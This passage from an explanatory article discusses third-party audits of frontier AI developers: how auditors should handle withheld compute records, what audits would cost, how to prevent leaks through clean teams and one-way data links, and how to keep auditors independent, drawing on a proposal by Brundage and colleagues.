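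A company might have a good reason for refusing. The site might be running classified work, or export controls might prevent a foreign auditor from seeing certain records. That would make the company look better, but the evidence would still be missing. The auditor should try to get it another way, perhaps through a colleague with a security clearance. If that failed, the hours would still be unexplained, and the report should state both the gap and the reason for it.

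Auditors with no legal right to demand records may need this rule most. In Illinois, an auditor will be entitled to what is "reasonably necessary" and could cite the AAL-2 list to argue that compute allocation records are a normal part of an audit. Elsewhere in the United States, an auditor's main leverage is what the report will say if the provider refuses to share records.

### Cost, leaks and the auditor's independence

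Audit costs are a bigger obstacle for some developers than for others. IBM spent about $10 million on its Granite 3 model, so an AAL-1 audit would add 3% to 6% to that cost. For a company just over the $500 million revenue threshold in the state laws, a higher-level audit at $5 million a year would take about 1% of revenue. Brundage and colleagues expect automation to reduce the price, though they acknowledge that auditors may spend the savings on more thorough testing as the risks grow. They also worry that companies that pay for audits will fall behind those that don't, so they want the whole industry to take part.

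Even the cheapest of these audits would probably cost the triage vendor too much. Brundage and colleagues do not propose one for companies that only build on others' models. They would audit the provider once and let its customers rely on the result, though the vendor would still need a smaller audit of its own tool.

Companies also fear leaks. A rival could learn from a log of training runs when the next model is due and how much the developer has spent on it, and the same audit firm may work for several competitors. Brundage and colleagues suggest borrowing the "clean teams" that companies use in mergers, whose members can read confidential material but take no part in decisions where it would give them an advantage. An audit firm could also divide the records among its staff so that nobody sees all of them.

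These precautions suit compute accounting fairly well. One or two members of the audit team could work on the company's premises, compare the logs with the declared runs, and tell the rest of the team only how much compute remains unexplained. Brundage and colleagues also describe technical options such as a one-way data link, which could show whether a data centre is still running an audited model without letting anyone send commands back in. Zero-knowledge proofs, a cryptographic method, could let a company prove a statement about its records without revealing them, but they still need too much computing to be practical at this scale.

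The hardest objection to answer is that a company that chooses and pays its own auditor can choose a lenient one. Brundage and colleagues point to Enron, the American energy company that collapsed after an accounting scandal. Enron paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, $25 million for auditing and $27 million for consulting, so Andersen stood to lose a lot of income by upsetting it.

They propose that fees should not depend on results, that lead auditors should hold no shares in the companies they audit, and that people who move between audit firms and AI companies should wait before working on matters involving their former employer. They also want a public body to inspect the auditors, as the United States has for auditors of listed companies. At AAL-3, someone other than the audited company would have to pay the auditor. The Illinois law does not require this, and developers there will hire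 their own auditors.

A limit on the share of an audit firm's fees that comes from one client would be difficult to apply because there are so few frontier developers. Other professions often treat 10% or 15% of annual fees as a warning sign. At 15%, a firm that charged one developer $3 million a year would need $20 million in total fees. Few specialist AI evaluators are likely to be that big. A large accounting firm could meet the limit easily but might have to hire those specialists as subcontractors.

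Brundage and colleagues have an interest in the outcome, since several work for organisations that evaluate AI models, such as METR and Apollo Research, and Brundage's institute, AVERI, promotes third-party audits of frontier AI. That is a reason to want someone else to estimate the costs and benefits, though not to dismiss the proposal. It also strengthens their case for documenting audits so that another auditor can repeat them. A second firm with the same logs could redo the chip-hour calculation and check whether the first was too generous about the unexplained remainder.
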